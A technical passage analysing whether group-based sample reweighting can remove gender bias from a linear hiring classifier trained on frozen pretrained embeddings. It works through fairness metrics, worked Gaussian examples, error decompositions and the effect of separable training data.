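# Can reweighting training samples by group repair bias in learned embeddings?

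## The classifier, the weights and the harms at issue

Reweighting is a machine-learning technique for training classifiers on unbalanced data. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows with its mistakes on the training examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's share of that loss by a weight, so a mistake on one example can add five times as much to the loss as the same mistake on another. Practitioners use it when one class is rare, as in fraud detection. They also use it when a classifier works worse for one group of people than for another, hoping to make that group's examples count as much as everyone else's.

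The best-known fairness version of reweighting comes from earlier work on census tables and credit records, where a classifier learns directly from recorded attributes. Many current classifiers are instead small models trained on the output of a large, fixed pretrained network, so weights on the training examples affect only the small model. If the pretrained network has already blurred or distorted information about one group, it is not obvious that giving that group's examples more weight can restore it.

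### A hiring tool with a frozen network

Suppose a recruitment company wants a tool that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies, so that recruiters can find surgeons, for example. The company feeds each biography to a pretrained network, which returns a vector of numbers, x, called the embedding. It then trains a head, a small classifier that computes a score w·x + b from the embedding and predicts "surgeon" when the score is above zero. The company never updates the network, so training changes only w and b, and each biography's embedding stays the same.

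The case follows an experiment in *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations and removed the sentence naming the occupation from each. One version of the classifier averaged pretrained word vectors over the remaining text and fed the averages to a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The task is harder than it sounds. For example, one invented biography in the paper describes a woman with years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes, and the correct label is "nurse". The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and used only two categories, man and woman, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They found that the classifier tended to miss women more often in occupations with few women.

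Two occupations, surgeon and nurse, are enough to set out the problem. Y is the label (the true occupation) and A is the group (here, gender). A cell is one combination of the two, such as female surgeons, so the hiring tool has four cells. Papers on spurious correlations usually call a cell a "group", which is confusing when "group" also means women or men in general.

### The weights

Hiding sex from a classifier can reduce bias, but not reliably. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this on several tables of personal data. On US census records, a decision tree predicted high income more often for men than for women, by 16.5 percentage points when it could use sex and by 16.7 points when it could not, because other columns acted as proxies for sex. On Dutch census data, hiding sex roughly halved the gap, from 34.9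 to 17.9 points.

Their alternative keeps the data intact and gives every example a weight that depends on its cell:

W(y, a) = P(Y = y) P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would have if label and group were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Suppose 45 percent of the company's biographies belong to male surgeons, 5 percent to female surgeons, 5 percent to male nurses and 45 percent to female nurses. Half the people are surgeons and half are women, so under independence each cell would hold 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The two large cells get a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.556 and the two small ones get 0.25/0.05 = 5. The crude rule "men are surgeons, women are nurses" is right for 90 percent of the original data but only 50 percent of the weighted data, which is chance level.

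Weighting samples by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y,A) is called joint balancing. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses it to define a "jointly balanced" version of any training distribution, and stresses that balancing classes alone, or groups alone, does not make label and group independent. In the hiring data, for example, surgeons and nurses are already equally common, and so are men and women. Balancing only classes or only groups would therefore give everyone a weight of 1, and gender would still predict occupation nine times out of ten.

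Joint balancing also differs from making all cells the same size, although the two coincide in the hiring example. In Kamiran and Calders's case of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women were successful. The weights are 1.5 for successful women, 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for unsuccessful men. In the weighted data both sexes succeed 60 percent of the time, the same as the overall rate in the original table. They wanted to preserve that rate because banks have a limited number of loans to give and universities a limited number of places.

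Making the cells equal in size would push the rate to 50 percent, and the gap between its weights and those from joint balancing is large for rare cells. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, has 1,387 images of blond men among its 162,770 training images. Joint balancing gives each of those images a weight of about 7.3, while equal-sized cells would require about 29.

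Such a scheme can be implemented in several ways. Upweighting multiplies the loss, as above. Upsampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws examples from small cells more often. Downsampling discards examples from the large cells until they match the small ones. With 1,000 biographies in the proportions above, upsampling trains the head on each female surgeon's biography nine times as often as on each male surgeon's, while downsampling keeps 50 biographies per cell and discards the other 800.

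LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, note that upweighting and upsampling are equivalent on average over random draws, and warn that terms vary between papers. For example, Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" for what this report calls upsampling. For a linear last layer, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that downsampling and a well-chosen loss weight give the same errors when examples vastly outnumber dimensions, but that the errors diverge as examples become scarce.

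The joint-balancing weights are now standard. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, trace them to a 2009 paper by Calders and colleagues, and the fairness toolkit AIF360 includes them as a ready-made step. Part of their appeal is that gender labels are needed only to train the head, so the company can later score a new biography without knowing the person's gender.

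### Measures that can disagree

Whether the weights have worked depends on what one measures, and the usual measures do not track one another.

Demographic parity requires the tool to predict "surgeon" for the same share of women as of men. Kamiran and Calders defined discrimination as the difference between those two shares, so they designed their weights to target demographic parity. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out that the weights still push a classifier towards demographic parity even when the person applying them cares about something else, such as missed diagnoses.

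De-Arteaga and colleagues define a gender's true positive rate for an occupation as P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y), where Ŷ is the predicted occupation, A is gender and Y is the true occupation. The true positive rate gap is one gender's rate minus the other's, so the gap for surgeons is calculated only from people who really are surgeons. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a gap of zero "equal opportunity". Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, requires Ŷ and A to be independent given Y. False positive rates must therefore also be equal, so a nurse's chance of being mistaken for a surgeon must not depend on gender.

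Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell. It comes from the literature on spurious correlations. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that, in such settings, a model can have high average accuracy and still do no better than guessing on its rarest cells. Unlike the other measures, worst-group accuracy does not directly compare men with women.

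A test set might contain 100 men (60 surgeons and 40 nurses) and 100 women (20 surgeons and 80 nurses). Here are three possible heads.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons found (of 60) | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| Male nurses labelled surgeons (of 40) | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Female surgeons found (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Female nurses labelled surgeons (of 80) | 30 | 8 | 24 |
| Men / women labelled surgeons (of 100 each) | 40 / 40 | 58 / 24 | 54 / 38 |
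| True positive rate, men / women | 67% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% |
| False positive rate, men / women | 0% / 38% | 25% / 10% | 30% / 30% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 75% | 70% |

Head 1 satisfies demographic parity exactly. It selects 40 surgeons among the men, but among the women it misses half of the surgeons and reaches the required selection rate by including 30 nurses. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity allows this, and add that such behaviour can arise without ill intent when one group has little training data. They also object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier, as it would here, where a perfect head would select 60 men and 20 women.

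Head 2 closes the true positive rate gap and has the best worst-group accuracy, but it violates equalised odds because it mislabels male nurses more often than female nurses. Only Head 3 satisfies equalised odds, but it is less accurate than Head 2 for every combination of gender and occupation. A claim that reweighting "closed the gap" therefore means little unless readers know which gap closed, and whether it closed because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse.

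### Three kinds of bias in a representation

People mean different things when they call an embedding "biased". Three of these meanings matter here, because a head trained on the embedding can respond differently to each.

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data only through a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. If the company averages word vectors, "she" and "her" shift a biography's embedding in a direction related to gender. In the company's data that direction also predicts "nurse", so the head learns to use it. This can happen even if the embedding contains good information about surgery and nursing, because the gender direction is easier to learn from.

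Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. A core feature always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, as when the four cells hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 percent of the data. They give the spurious feature four times the scale of the core feature so that a model learns it faster. A model trained in the ordinary way then relies mainly on the spurious feature and memorises the exceptions. When the researchers cut the large cells to the size of the small ones, the model switches to the core feature.

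A different problem arises when the label signal is weaker for one group, so that the embedding separates surgeons from nurses less well for that group. Suppose a single coordinate of the embedding carries all the information about occupation. Surgeons average +1 on it and nurses −1, for both genders, but the standard deviation around those averages is 0.5 for men and 1.5 for women. If the scatter follows a bell curve and the two occupations are equally common within each gender, the best cut-off is zero for everyone. It misclassifies about 2 percent of men and 25 percent of women. A head trained on women alone would pick the same cut-off and make the same mistakes, so reweighting its training samples by gender would not help.

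One possible cause is the text itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn profiles in which women described their accomplishments more modestly than men and made less use of free-form fields, which could give a network less information to use. They also relate their work to an older concern in the fairness literature, "differential subgroup validity", where the chosen attributes predict the outcome better for some groups than for others. LaBonte and colleagues studied networks that they had fine-tuned, that is, trained further on the task at hand. Among examples with the same label, they found that the embeddings of minority cells varied more along their direction of greatest variation than those of the majority cell. They suggest this as a potential source of the accuracy gaps but have not shown that it causes them.

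The third possibility is a group-specific label signal. The embedding may hold plenty of information about both women's and men's occupations, but in different directions. Perhaps male surgeons' biographies tend to list procedures, while female surgeons' biographies tend to list hospitals and training. Suppose the first coordinate separates male surgeons from male nurses, with averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 for women. Let the second coordinate do the reverse. A head trained for either group alone is wrong about 2 percent of the time on that group. If the company uses the men's head for everyone, its predictions for women will be no better than chance. A single linear head that treats the two groups equally has to point halfway between the two directions, and it is wrong about 19 percent of the time for both groups.

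A recruiter who sees only that the tool misses female surgeons can't tell which of these problems is responsible, because any of them, or a mixture, could produce the same true positive rate gap. Fitting a head to women's biographies alone helps to tell them apart, given enough biographies. If that head still does badly, the signal is weak. If it does well, the information is present but the shared head isn't using it, either because it uses gender as a shortcut or because the two groups need different heads.

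### Allocation and representation

So far "bias" has meant a property of vectors or of error rates, which harms people only through its consequences. The usual terms for those harms come from Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, who divided them into two categories in 2017. Crawford presented the categories to a large audience of machine-learning researchers that year in a conference keynote, "The Trouble with Bias", and Gizmodo reported on the talk.

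An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource from some people or groups. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives employment, finance and housing as the typical settings. For example, a female surgeon suffers an allocation harm if the hiring tool labels her a nurse and no recruiter contacts her as a result.

A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group. Image searches for "doctor" that return mostly men are a common example. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) relays several sub-types from the 2017 work, among them stereotyping, denigration and the failure to recognise a group at all, and contrasts the two categories by their tempo: allocation harms happen in transactions, while representational harms work slowly on beliefs and attitudes. They often lie upstream of allocation harms too, since a recruiter who has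 absorbed the idea that surgeons are men may need no software to pass over a woman. (The word "representation" is unlucky here. Engineers also use it for the embedding itself, and a biased embedding can lead to either sort of harm.)

The hiring tool belongs mainly under allocation harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, classifies the biographies experiment the same way, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say they study the "potential allocation harms" of biased representations. The harms are potential because the study measured how often a classifier recognised people's occupations, and nobody in it gained or lost a job.

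*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a third category, "capability fairness", for whether a language model performs equally well across groups, or at least differs only with good reason. Performance benchmarks are easier to build than records of outcomes such as who got a loan. It is reasonable to expect gaps in performance to lead to harms downstream, but they may not. In hiring, for example, the effect of a gap in true positive rate on who gets an interview also depends on the recruiter, the length of the shortlist and the other applicants on it.

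Suppose the embedding is fixed, the head is linear, and the company can choose any weights for its training examples. Which of the three biases in the representation can the company remove from the head's predictions by choosing weights? And when the weights do close a measured gap, do the people who were losing opportunities because of it get those opportunities?

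## What sample weights change when the embedding stays fixed

From here on, z stands for the embedding, which leaves x for the biography that went into the network. The company has n biographies with embeddings z_i, occupations y_i and genders a_i. It picks the head f that minimises the weighted loss

L(f) = (1/n) Σ_i W(y_i, a_i) · ℓ(f(z_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. With plenty of data, the average settles down to a sum over the four cells:

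L(f) = Σ_(y,a) W(y, a) · P(y, a) · E[ℓ(f(z), y) | Y = y, A = a]

The weights only multiply P(y, a), the share of the data in each cell. Training a head with weights therefore produces the same head as ordinary training on a population with cell shares Q(y, a) proportional to W(y, a)P(y, a). The distribution of embeddings within each cell, P(z | y, a), stays the same. The weights can change how much each cell counts, but not where its embeddings lie, how spread out they are or how much they overlap with those of other cells.

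This is also why upweighting and downsampling agree when data are plentiful. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) proves this for any loss and any distribution of embeddings. In both procedures, the group proportions P(y, a) cancel, so each of the four groups keeps its distribution of embeddings and gets a quarter of the total weight.

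The weights also affect only the head they were used to train. If the company later trains a second head on the same embeddings, say to tell surgeons from anaesthetists, someone has to deal again with any bias in how the network represents women's biographies. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a linear head can ignore group-related information only if a linear projection can remove that information from the representation, and that balancing the data cannot by itself give a representation this property.

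### A constant for each group

Suppose the head receives gender as an input and is flexible enough to learn the true log-odds of "surgeon" against "nurse". Code surgeons as y = +1 and nurses as y = −1. By Bayes' rule, the weighted head learns

log-odds(z, a) = log [P(z | +1, a) / P(z | −1, a)] + log [P(+1, a) / P(−1, a)] + log [W(+1, a) / W(−1, a)]

The first term is the evidence in the embedding, and the second is the base rate of surgeons within the gender. The weights add only the third term, which is a constant for each gender.

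If the company gives all women the same extra weight, surgeons and nurses alike, the ratio W(+1, a)/W(−1, a) is 1, its logarithm is zero and the head doesn't change. If the company weights female surgeons differently from female nurses, every woman's score moves by the same amount, so some women cross the cut-off but their ranking relative to one another stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between training and use. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), weighting then has an effect in large samples only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the finding to Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that the unweighted fit of a well-specified model is the best one in large samples. *When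 is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reaches the same result for kernel regression and recommends choosing weights there only to keep the variance low, which can justify uniform weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) proves that, when a linear model is correct, a scheme for choosing how strongly to weight the regression approaches no weighting as data accumulate.

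Since the second result shows that cell weights only add a constant, the company could train an unweighted head and add the constant afterwards. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) does this for rare classes by subtracting the log of each class's training frequency from its score. It also points out that the correction requires calibrated scores, which means that about 70 percent of the biographies scored at 70 percent should be surgeons.

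For joint balancing, Ionescu and colleagues derive the constant as logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g), where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)] and g is the group. Joint balancing thus shifts each group's scores as though the group had the overall base rate instead of its own.

Three small cases show how much reweighting can achieve with a fixed embedding. In each, the label is y = ±1, gender is a = +1 for men and −1 for women, the head receives gender as an input, and every feature is Gaussian with variance 1 within each combination of label and gender. Data are unlimited, so none of the errors come from small samples. The table gives the percentage of surgeons found (the true positive rate) and of nurses mislabelled as surgeons (the false positive rate).

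| | Surgeons found, men / women | Nurses mislabelled, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, no weights | 98.7 / 77.9 | 22.1 / 1.3 |
| Case 1, joint balancing | 93.3 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Case 2, no weights | 93.3 / 69.1 | 6.7 / 30.9 |
| Case 2, all women upweighted | 93.3 / 69.1 | 6.7 / 30.9 |
| Case 2, only female surgeons upweighted | 93.3 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 69.1 |
| Case 3, no weights | 92.6 / 65.4 | 7.4 / 34.6 |
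| Case 3, genders weighted equally | 85.6 / 85.6 | 14.4 / 14.4 |
| Case 3, separate heads | 93.3 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |

### Case 1: a spurious feature

The embedding is a single number z, whose mean is +1.5 for surgeons and −1.5 for nurses, for both genders. Gender matches occupation in 90 percent of the data, as in the company's biographies.

For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means ±1.5, the evidence term is 3z. The base rate adds log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 for men and subtracts it for women, so the unweighted head learns 3z + 2.197a. It labels a man a surgeon if z is above −0.732 and a woman a surgeon if z is above +0.732. The head therefore correctly labels Φ(1.5 + 0.732) = 98.7 percent of male surgeons and Φ(1.5 − 0.732) = 77.9 percent of female surgeons, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

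Overall error rates would not show any of this. The head misclassifies 3.4 percent of both men and women, because the stereotype lowers accuracy for male nurses as much as for female surgeons.

Joint balancing cancels the 2.197a term, so the log-odds become 3z and the cut-off is z = 0 for everyone. The head then correctly identifies 93.3 percent of surgeons of either gender. On data like the company's own, errors rise from about 34 to 67 per thousand biographies, because gender was a useful clue to occupation there. Among applicants with no link between gender and occupation, errors would fall from 117 to 67 per thousand. Whether the weights help or hurt accuracy therefore depends on the population the tool is used on.

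Case 1 is the best case for reweighting. Welfert and colleagues prove a more general version for heads with squared loss, where each cell is a Gaussian cloud in many dimensions. They assume that all the clouds have the same shape and that the two rare cells are equally rare. They also assume that the step between classes is the same in both groups and perpendicular to the step between groups, in a geometry that accounts for the clouds' shape. Under those conditions, equal cell weights always lower the error in the worst cell, and their formulas imply that the head no longer depends on the direction separating the groups.

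The head doesn't strictly need gender as an input here. If the embedding carried only a noisy trace of gender in a second coordinate, unrelated to occupation once gender is known, balancing would make that coordinate useless for predicting occupation and the head would ignore it. The example does depend on z having the same distribution for male and female surgeons, and likewise for nurses. Suppose men's values were all 0.5 higher and women's 0.5 lower, and the head did not have gender as an input. After joint balancing, the common cut-off would still be zero, and the head would correctly identify 97.7 percent of male surgeons and 84.1 percent of female surgeons. No choice of weights could close that gap, because the same cut-off on z applies to everyone.

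A deeper difficulty is that it may be impossible to tell from labels, groups and scores whether the correlation between group and label is spurious. Hardt and colleagues construct an example almost identical to case 1, in which group agrees with label 88 percent of the time and a separate feature depends only on the label. The most accurate score adds the group to the feature, and the fair-looking score uses the feature alone. In their second example, a feature such as income directly determines the chance of repaying a loan, and group matters only because incomes differ. Here the most accurate score is income alone, and satisfying equalised odds requires subtracting the group from it. The joint distribution of label, group and both scores is exactly the same in the two examples.

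By the formula above, joint balancing produces the equalised-odds score in either world. In one, this removes a stereotype, and in the other, it adds a group adjustment to a score that had none. The company can't tell from error rates which of these it has done, so it needs to know how the correlation arose to justify the weights.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated groups whose base rates really differ. In one set-up, a group making up a fifth of the data had a true event rate of 13.5 percent, against 10 percent for everyone else. Joint balancing lowered that group's log-odds by 0.26, and the share of its true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. When the higher-rate group was instead the majority, its log-odds shifted by only 0.07 and its miss rate rose by 2 points. Small groups shift most because the overall rate lies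 closer to the larger group's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points throughout, so the extra missed cases are easy to overlook.

### Case 2: a weaker label signal

The embedding is again one number, with a mean of ±1.5 for men and ±0.5 for women. All four combinations of gender and occupation are the same size, so there is no correlation between gender and occupation for the weights to remove.

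The log-odds are 3z for men and z for women, so the cut-off is zero for both, and the head correctly classifies Φ(1.5) = 93.3 percent of male surgeons and Φ(0.5) = 69.1 percent of female surgeons. Doubling every woman's weight, or multiplying it by a hundred, changes no decision. A simpler head with the same slope for men and women would also keep its cut-off at zero, because the distributions of surgeons and nurses mirror each other within each gender. If the distributions were asymmetric, reweighting might shift the simpler head's cut-off somewhat, but it still would not shift the cut-off of a head that learned the true log-odds.

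The company can close the gap by upweighting only the female surgeons. A weight of e ≈ 2.72 adds 1 to every woman's log-odds and moves the women's cut-off to −1. The head then correctly labels 93.3 percent of surgeons of either gender, so the true positive rate gap is zero, but that measure doesn't count nurses mislabelled as surgeons. The share of nurses mislabelled this way rises from 30.9 to 69.1 percent among women, compared with 6.7 percent among men. The head's accuracy for women drops from 69.1 to 62.1 percent, and 43 percent of the women it labels surgeons are nurses, which matters to a recruiter working down a shortlist.

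Choosing a better cut-off wouldn't help either. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen surgeon scores higher than a randomly chosen nurse. Computed within each gender, the AUC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 for men and Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 for women. Adding a constant to every woman's score doesn't change how women rank against each other, so the women's AUC is 0.760 before and after weighting. In an embedding with many dimensions, weights can change the head's direction and therefore the within-group AUC, but they can't raise it above the AUC of the best possible score, the likelihood ratio P(z | +1, a)/P(z | −1, a), which doesn't depend on the weights.

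Hardt and colleagues show that when a decision-maker can adjust only the cut-offs, choosing randomly between them if necessary, the rates that all groups can share lie on or below the lowest group's curve. In case 2, equalised odds therefore means bringing men's results down to the women's curve. Equal opportunity is less demanding. The company could satisfy it by raising the men's cut-off to +1, so that the head finds only 69.1 percent of surgeons of either gender. It would then mislabel 0.6 percent of male nurses and 30.9 percent of female nurses.

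Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, turn this into a theorem. They use Chernoff information to measure how separable a group's labels are. It approximates the rate at which the best classifier's error shrinks as the classes move apart. For two Gaussians with variance 1, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 8, which is 1.125 for the men in case 2 and 0.125 for the women. When the two groups' values differ, equalising true positive rates (strictly, their exponential approximations) always gives at least one group a worse cut-off than its own best. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) uses the difference between the groups' values as a fairness measure and relates it to how steeply accuracy falls as fairness improves.

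Dutta and colleagues argue that accuracy on biased data is a poor measure of a classifier, and prove that there is always some "ideal" distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In case 2, the women's cut-off of −1 would be the most accurate if female nurses averaged −2.5 instead of −0.5. This is a reasonable argument about what the data would look like in a fairer world or with a fairer network. But the company has to classify women using their current embeddings, and a cut-off of −1 would still label 69 percent of the female nurses as surgeons.

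### Case 3: a group-specific label signal

Now the embedding has two coordinates. For men, the first has mean ±1.5 depending on occupation and the second is pure noise. For women it is the other way round. Men make up 90 percent of the data, and half of each gender are surgeons.

Gender and occupation are already independent here, so joint balancing gives every sample a weight of 1 and changes nothing. The imbalance is between the genders, and only weights that equalise groups or cells will affect it.

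Suppose the company fits a single linear head by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the score and y. The coefficient on each coordinate is then its average product with y divided by its average square, which gives 1.35/3.025 = 0.446 for the men's coordinate and 0.15/1.225 = 0.122 for the women's. The head points mostly along the men's direction and identifies 92.6 percent of male surgeons and 65.4 percent of female surgeons. Adding each person's gender as an input makes no difference, because it only allows separate cut-offs for men and women, and both cut-offs are already right.

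When women as a whole get as much weight as men, the two coefficients become equal and the head finds Φ(1.5/√2) = 85.6 percent of surgeons in both groups, which closes the gap. Unlike in case 2, women's false positive rate also falls, from 34.6 to 14.4 percent. But in every thousand biographies, the head makes about 63 more errors on the 900 men and 20 fewer on the 100 women.

A linear head with its cut-off at zero correctly identifies a fraction Φ(m) of the male surgeons and Φ(f) of the female surgeons, where m² + f² = 2.25. Changing the sample weights moves (m, f) along that circle, so it can raise one group's fraction only by lowering the other's. Weighting the two groups equally gives the worse-off group its best result, and weighting the women more heavily than that would leave the men worse off than the women.

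The weights have an effect only because the head is misspecified. The true log-odds are 3 times the first coordinate for men and 3 times the second for women, and no single linear rule matches both. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* explains that when a model cannot represent the true function, different weights lead to different nearest approximations. If the company adds the products of gender with each coordinate as inputs, which amounts to training separate heads, the model becomes well specified. Accuracy is then 93.3 percent for each gender, and weighting the genders again has no effect.

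*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) develops this remedy, training a separate classifier for each group and then choosing the combination with the lowest joint loss. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) call the gain from separate classifiers the "benefit-of-splitting" and work out when any classifier that ignores group must do noticeably worse. In practice, separate classifiers treat two people with identical embeddings differently because of their gender, which the law or the company's own principles may rule out. Each classifier also learns from fewer examples. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyzes separate ridge regressions (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and finds that each group's error includes its own variance term, which grows as that group's examples become scarce relative to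 the number of dimensions.

In case 3, the shared head's within-group AUC is 0.980 for men and 0.713 for women, a pattern similar to case 2. The two cases differ when a head is trained on women alone, which reaches 0.983 in case 3 but stays at 0.760 in case 2. In case 1, the unweighted head's AUC is 0.983 for both genders, despite a gap of 21 points in surgeons found. Hardt and colleagues call these "matching" ROC curves. The groups are at different points on the same curve, so changing the cut-offs can bring them together without making the curve itself worse.

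### Noise, bias and variance

Real embeddings will mix the three cases, and the company needs some way of finding out how much of a gap each remedy could close. The most useful tool for this comes from Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, who split each group's expected error into three parts:

error_a = noise_a + bias_a + variance_a

Noise is the error that even the best predictor would make from the available features. Bias comes from the difference between that predictor and the typical model the training procedure produces. (This is statistical bias, not unfairness.) Variance comes from how much models trained on different samples differ from the typical one. For error rates, the terms need some sign corrections, because a model that departs from the best prediction is occasionally right by luck. The error gap between two groups is the sum of their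 differences in noise, bias and variance.

When the gap between groups comes from a difference in variance, collecting more examples may help, especially from the group with fewer. When it comes from a difference in bias, a more flexible model may help. Chen and colleagues prove that when the noise differs, no model can remove the gap in expectation without additional information, unless it adds bias or variance compared with the best predictor. They argue that most fairness methods offset a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance.

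In case 2, all the error is noise, 6.7 percent for men and 30.9 percent for women. Upweighting female surgeons offsets it by deliberately making the head worse for women overall. In case 3, the noise is 6.7 percent for both genders. The shared head's remaining errors, few for men and many for women, come from bias, because one straight boundary can't fit both genders. Reweighting divides that bias more evenly between them, while a more flexible head removes it.

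Case 1 is awkward for this scheme because the classification of the gap in true positive rates depends on the data used. On the company's own data, the scheme counts the unweighted head's gap as noise, because that head is the best possible predictor there. On jointly balanced data, the noise is the same in every cell, so the scheme counts the same gap as bias. An analyst who wants to know whether a gap comes from a spurious feature should therefore do the decomposition on balanced data, or on data from the population where the tool will be used.

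Chen and colleagues tried the approach on three prediction tasks. On US census records, a random forest missed 38.8 percent of high-earning men and 44.8 percent of high-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed cases by 40 percent, which suggests that much of it was due to variance. Extrapolating the curves to unlimited data left a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2 percent of high-earning women but only 15.7 percent of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded variables explain men's salaries better in those jobs. More detailed job categories might help with this gap, but adding more people with the same variables probably would not.

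A model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The researchers estimate that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the difference. The third task was predicting deaths in intensive care from clinical notes on 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3 and 10.9 percent), but the model's error rates for them were very different, so base rates alone don't explain the gap. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups.

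They also found in preliminary tests that case 3's remedy, separate classifiers for each group, made errors more common in every group because each classifier had less data to learn from. A company with few biographies of women might see the same result, in which case a shared head with equal weights could be better even if the label signals differ.

Feature noise can make errors differ between groups even when the network adds no more noise to one group's features than to another's. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show this for linear regression with unlimited data and the same random noise added to everyone's features. The noise flattens the fitted line and pulls predictions towards the overall average, so a group whose average lies far from it is systematically over- or underestimated. Giving the model group membership removes this average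 error, but people with the same true features then receive different predictions depending on their group.

Noise is hard to measure directly because the error level at which a learning curve flattens also includes bias that more data won't remove. Chen and colleagues note that noise estimates have no guaranteed rate of convergence without further assumptions, and estimation is even harder when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. A sensible approach is to plot error against sample size for each gender, then fit a more flexible head, and suspect noise if women's errors remain high after both steps.

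For a frozen network, "noise" means only the error that remains given z. The biography may contain clues to occupation that the network discarded. Dutta and colleagues prove that an extra feature makes a group's labels more separable only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Nothing computed from z alone can add such information, but a second network reading the same biography could, so the company might be able to reduce the noise for women without asking them for anything new.

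## How sample size and dimension limit the effect of weights

The calculations so far assumed unlimited data. A real company may have only a few thousand labelled biographies and an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, and the weights can then have much less effect than the formulas predict, or in the extreme case none. A linear head with d coefficients and an intercept can fit any labels on d + 1 examples, unless the embeddings all happen to lie on one hyperplane. Once the head classifies every training example correctly, there are no training errors left for the weights to trade off.

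### When the head can separate the training data

Take an embedding with a single coordinate z, nine nurses at z = −1 and one surgeon at z = +1. The head's score is wz + b, and the company multiplies the surgeon's loss by ω. An example's margin is its score times its label (+1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses), so a positive margin means a correct prediction. With the loss e^(−margin), which behaves like logistic loss once margins are large, the total is

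9e^(−(w − b)) + ωe^(−(w + b))

For a given slope w, the best intercept is b = ½ log(ω/9), which puts the cut-off at

z = log(9/ω) / (2w)

When the slope w is 1, the cut-off is 1.10 without weighting, so the head misses the surgeon. A weight of ω = 9 moves the cut-off to 0, and ω = 81 moves it to −1.10. But a larger w always lowers the loss, so w keeps growing as training continues, and all three cut-offs approach 0, halfway between the surgeon and the nurses. They are 0.11, 0 and −0.11 at w = 10, and almost identical by w = 100.

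The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear boundary separates the data perfectly, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the theorem for losses with exponential tails in general. With such a loss, multiplying an example's loss by ω is like subtracting log ω from its margin, and this fixed amount matters less as the margins grow without limit.

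The shared end point is harmless in the ten-person example, but it may not be when there are many dimensions. Suppose the company has 20 biographies in its usual proportions: nine male surgeons, nine female nurses, one female surgeon and one male nurse. One coordinate of the embedding is ±0.2 depending on occupation, and another is ±1 depending on gender. Each biography also has its own "private" coordinate, equal to 1 for that biography and 0 for the other 19. These 20 coordinates represent the incidental details that let a head memorise a single training example.

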